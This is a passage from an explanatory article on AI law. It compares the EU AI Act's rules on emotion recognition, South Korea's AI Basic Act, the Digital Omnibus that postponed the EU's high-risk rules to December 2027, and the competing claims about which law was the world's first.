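If a company in the EU sells software that infers people's emotions from video of their faces, the Act's requirements depend almost entirely on who uses the software and where.

| User | Result under the Act |
|---|---|
| An employer in the EU, to monitor staff | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Police in the EU, to question suspects | Allowed as a high-risk system, if other law permits it |
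| An EU country's security service, only for national security | Outside the Act |
| An employer abroad, to monitor staff there | Outside the Act, including the sale |

The ban has applied to the employer since February 2025. If the employer has a genuine medical or safety reason, the software counts as a high-risk system rather than a banned one. A private employer would then not have to register its use of the software or assess its effect on fundamental rights.

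The ban on emotion recognition does not cover police, unless a force wants to monitor its own staff. From December 2027, the provider of a system used by police must meet the high-risk requirements, and it needs an outside assessment if it has not fully applied official standards. The force must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, but the public will not see the results. Anyone who uses emotion recognition must normally tell the people exposed to it. The Act waives this duty where the law permits the system for investigating crime, so a suspect may never learn that it was used.

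This difference is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy. Wachter, citing a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, says that such software has "little to no ability" to measure people's reactions objectively. If it cannot detect anger in an office worker, it is unlikely to do better with a frightened suspect, whom a mistake could harm far more. AlgorithmWatch and its partners conclude that the EU is willing to test the most intrusive systems on the most marginalised people.

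The security service could use the same software with no duties under the Act, even if the company had developed it for the police. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights may still restrict what the service does.

The employer abroad could legally buy the software for a purpose banned in the EU, and the seller would not have to supply the documentation or safeguards that the Act requires for high-risk systems in the EU. But if the employer used the software's scores to manage staff in a Paris office, the Act would apply to the employer, because it covers foreign companies when the output of their systems is used in the EU.

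## South Korea's rival claim and the EU's delayed rules, 2025 to 2026

South Korea's parliament passed its own cross-sector AI law six months after the EU signed the AI Act. The Korean law took effect all at once on 22 January 2026, when the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply. Six months later the EU postponed those requirements. Which law came first therefore depends on whether one counts from the day a law is passed or the day companies have to obey it.

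### What the AI Basic Act requires

The Korean law is usually called the AI Basic Act. Its full title, in the English translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. According to the OECD (2026), legislators introduced a first bill in July 2020, later merged 19 bills into one, and passed it on 26 December 2024.

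Much of the law is industrial policy, such as support for research, training data, data centres and start-ups. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that Korean lawmakers say 80 to 90 percent of the law is devoted to promoting industry. The rest contains three main sets of duties, which the science ministry explained at a briefing the day before the law took effect (Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*).

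- **Generative AI.** Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses it, and must label what it produces. Realistic deepfakes need a label that people will notice, while a cartoon may carry an invisible watermark.
- **High-impact AI.** This means AI used in ten areas, including hiring, loan screening, healthcare, nuclear power and criminal investigation. Companies must ensure human oversight and publish their plans for reducing risks and protecting users.
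- **The most powerful models.** Developers have safety duties if they used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model, the model uses cutting-edge technology, and it could broadly and significantly affect people's fundamental rights. All three conditions must hold.

At the start, according to the government, only the rules on generative AI applied to anything already on the market. The ministry does not count a system as high-impact if a person takes part in the final decision, and it believed that no service in South Korea yet qualified as high-impact. It also believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions for the safety duties, according to the Korea Herald report *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

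The law covers foreign companies that serve Korean users. Officials can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,400) if it ignores an order to correct a breach. They have promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027, and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. The ministry has said it may extend this grace period.

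### First or second?

Like the EU's slogan, the Korean claim has several versions. The broadest appears in Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026), which reported that the country had introduced "what it says is the world's first comprehensive set of laws" on AI. The article quotes no official using those words.

When the bill passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) described it as the second such law in the world and cited the AI Act as a precedent. In January 2026 the ministry still called the law the second to be enacted, while South Korean media called it the first to take effect, according to The Star's *South Korean law to regulate AI takes effect* (2026), an AFP report. However, PetaPixel's *South Korea’s Landmark Laws Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the government claimed a "world first" for full enforcement at national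 level.

This narrower claim rests on the whole Korean law taking effect at once, while the EU was phasing its law in until 2027. South Korea did have a complete cross-sector AI law in effect before the EU. But Digital Today overstated the difference when it wrote that the AI Act would "take effect in 2027". By January 2026 the Act had been in force for almost 18 months, its bans had applied for nearly a year, and providers of general-purpose models had been subject to duties since August 2025. "Enforcement" is also an odd word for the Korean law's start, because the government had just suspended its fines.

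Others rank South Korea second. In *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex, Yoo (2026) calls it the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to adopt a comprehensive regime. That is correct, but the headline is wrong because the EU has still not fully implemented its law. Lee reconciles the two claims by calling the Korean law the first *national* framework of its kind, "following the one passed by the European Union".

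Korean officials also claimed that theirs was the first law with safety duties for the most advanced models. This was wrong unless they were comparing only individual countries, because the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025. Jie contrasts South Korea's technical threshold with the EU's focus on how people use AI, but the EU also has a technical threshold, which is a tenth of South Korea's. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to *Scope and objectives*, a European Commission question-and-answer page. Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's deputy minister for AI policy, played down South Korea's claim to be first. "This is not about boasting that we are the first in the world," he told reporters two days before the law took effect.

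### Is the Korean law symbolic?

Some Korean companies would have preferred not to be first. "There's a bit of resentment," said Lim Jung-wook, co-head of the industry group Startup Alliance. Its members complained that important details were still unsettled. In the group's survey of 101 AI start-ups in December 2025, 98 percent said they were not ready to comply. One lawmaker had proposed delaying the law until 2029.

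Other critics think the law does too little. Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, reports warnings that it could become merely symbolic, because the government had deferred penalties and already planned revisions, and was still building up its regulators. The Stimson Center's earlier analysis, *South Korea’s Evolving AI Regulations*, predicted a limited impact "regardless of the fanfare", partly because the law does not restrict criminal misuse of AI.

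Lee gives the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which people used in January 2026 to turn ordinary photos into sexual images. The AI Basic Act would only have required xAI to label the images, with a fine of at most 30 million won if it did not. Victims have some protection under a separate Korean law, which punishes people who make sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them with up to five years in prison.

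"Symbolic" is a fair description of the law's first year, with nothing in two of its categories and no fines. The description will be less fair if officials start imposing penalties in 2027, although a large company could easily afford the maximum fine.

### Which EU rules apply now

The AI Act's bans, its duties for general-purpose models and a duty on companies to train their staff in using AI all began on schedule in 2025. The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models for the first year, so their position was similar to that of the Korean duties now.

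On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines. New transparency duties began the same day. Companies must now tell users when they are talking to a chatbot, label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

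By late August the AI Office had not taken action against any company, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). But more than 180 organisations had signed the Commission's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, and Anthropic had announced that its future Claude models would put an invisible watermark in their text to comply with the Act.

The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from the same date in August. They include most of the Act's rules for employers' software, credit scoring, schools and police forces, and so account for most of its cross-sector reach in practice.

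### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a single bill amending several laws, on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament gave final approval on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for high-risk systems.

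The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these new dates:

| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks, for generative systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

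The delay gives companies 16 more months to sell hiring or credit software that may never have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. A high-risk system put on the market before the rules apply stays exempt until someone significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

As of December 2026, neither law applies the requirements meant to make AI safe and fair to software that ranks job applicants for a human recruiter. The EU classifies such software as high-risk, but its requirements don't start until December 2027. South Korea includes hiring among its ten high-impact areas, but the software falls outside the category because the recruiter makes the final decision. Older laws on privacy and discrimination still apply.

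The Omnibus also loosened several duties:

- Companies must now only "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI. Before, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Small and medium-sized companies, and some larger ones, may use simplified technical documentation.
- An AI component whose only job is convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer makes a product high-risk, unless its failure would endanger people.
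- The Commission may switch off particular requirements for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection.
- More companies may process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias.

The same law moved machinery to the sectoral approach. It also shortened the database entries for listed systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. The Commission had wanted to abolish those entries.

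Some changes weakened the Act, but others expanded the AI Office's powers. The office gained sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect these companies' premises and impose daily penalties on those that do not cooperate.

The most prominent addition was a ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of real people ("nudifier" apps). It also bars companies from selling a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical skill and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The ban therefore covers cases like Grok's, for which the Korean law requires only a label.

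Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools may be patchy at first. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

### Why the EU delayed its rules

The legislators' official reason for the delay, given in the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is that the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national bodies that supervise companies and certify products. The Commission had asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and both organisations missed the August 2025 deadline.

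Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks the debate has blamed the standards too much. They are voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways, so the rules could legally have applied without them. But the Act cannot work without national authorities, and governments had not finished setting them up. The warning about Belgium, Austria and Croatia a year later suggests she was right to stress this. The official reason explains the delay well, but not why the EU also weakened the duty to train staff or the registration rules. The legislators justified those changes by citing the burden on companies.

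Nine rights groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, argue in a joint analysis (AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*) that the EU reopened the AI Act before its main safeguards had been tried and without a proper impact assessment. They also argue that powerful companies will now treat the period before any new law applies as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". The groups do not dispute that nudifier apps cause harm, but they object that legislators added a ban on them to a bill presented as technical simplification, while leaving emotion recognition on migrants legal.

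In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also criticises the delay, but because she believes the Act overregulates high-risk AI. She writes that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" when it should have redesigned the rules. A start-up that does not know which safety assessments it needs may be just as unsure in December 2027. She also argues that complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers and money to deal with them, which protects nobody's rights. She welcomes the nudifier ban, however, because it addresses a specific problem.

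The two sides disagree most about whether the Act should apply across sectors, the feature that earned it the name "comprehensive". Raposo doubts that one set of standards can serve healthcare, policing and education, because "a standard workable for one is close to meaningless for another". The rights groups think a general law is necessary because the harms of AI do not fit into product categories. They give the example of a machinery safety law, which may stop a robot from injuring a worker but was not designed for software that sets the worker's pace or monitors performance. Both sides could be right, because workable standards for a general law may be hard to write even if some harms would go unregulated without one. The Omnibus moved the Act a little towards Raposo's view by leaving more to the laws on particular products.

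### The liability law that the EU dropped

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second AI law to accompany the Act, an AI liability directive to help people who sue for harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. Without such help, a rejected job applicant may find it almost impossible to prove why a system made a mistake.

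The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People harmed by AI still have some remedies, since national liability laws apply and the EU's revised directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software. But the withdrawal left the EU with the AI Act, which was meant to prevent harm, and without the directive meant to help victims afterwards.

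### Who still uses the slogan

The Commission still uses the slogan while defending the delay. At the top of its main web page on the Act, updated after the Omnibus, it calls the Act "the first-ever legal framework on AI" and then "the first-ever comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide" (European Commission). China's earlier rules disprove the first claim but not the second. Further down, the Commission presents the postponement as a way to keep the rules "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly". In its questions and answers, it calls the Act "the world's first comprehensive law for AI" and argues that companies need more time because the standards are late.

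A legislature can be the first to pass a law and still postpone parts of it. But a reader who sees only the opening lines would not learn that the requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

The Commission left the slogan out of its August 2026 announcement that enforcement had begun, and wrote instead about giving people and businesses confidence in AI. Journalists have differed over whether to use it. When the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, Hilotin wrote in *AI law kicks in*, a Gulf News explainer, that the EU had made history by "enforcing the world's first comprehensive artificial intelligence (AI) law", although the Commission could not enforce those duties until a year later. In August 2026, Axios called the Act a "landmark".

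### The dates side by side

| Law or rules | Passed or signed | In force | Main duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: recommendation algorithms | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 1 March 2022 |
| China: deep synthesis | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 10 January 2023 |
| China: generative AI | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| EU: AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024 | Bans: 2 February 2025<br>General-purpose models: 2 August 2025<br>Transparency: 2 August 2026<br>High-risk uses: 2 December 2027<br>High-risk AI in products: 2 August 2028 |
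| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2026, with no fines until at least January 2027 |
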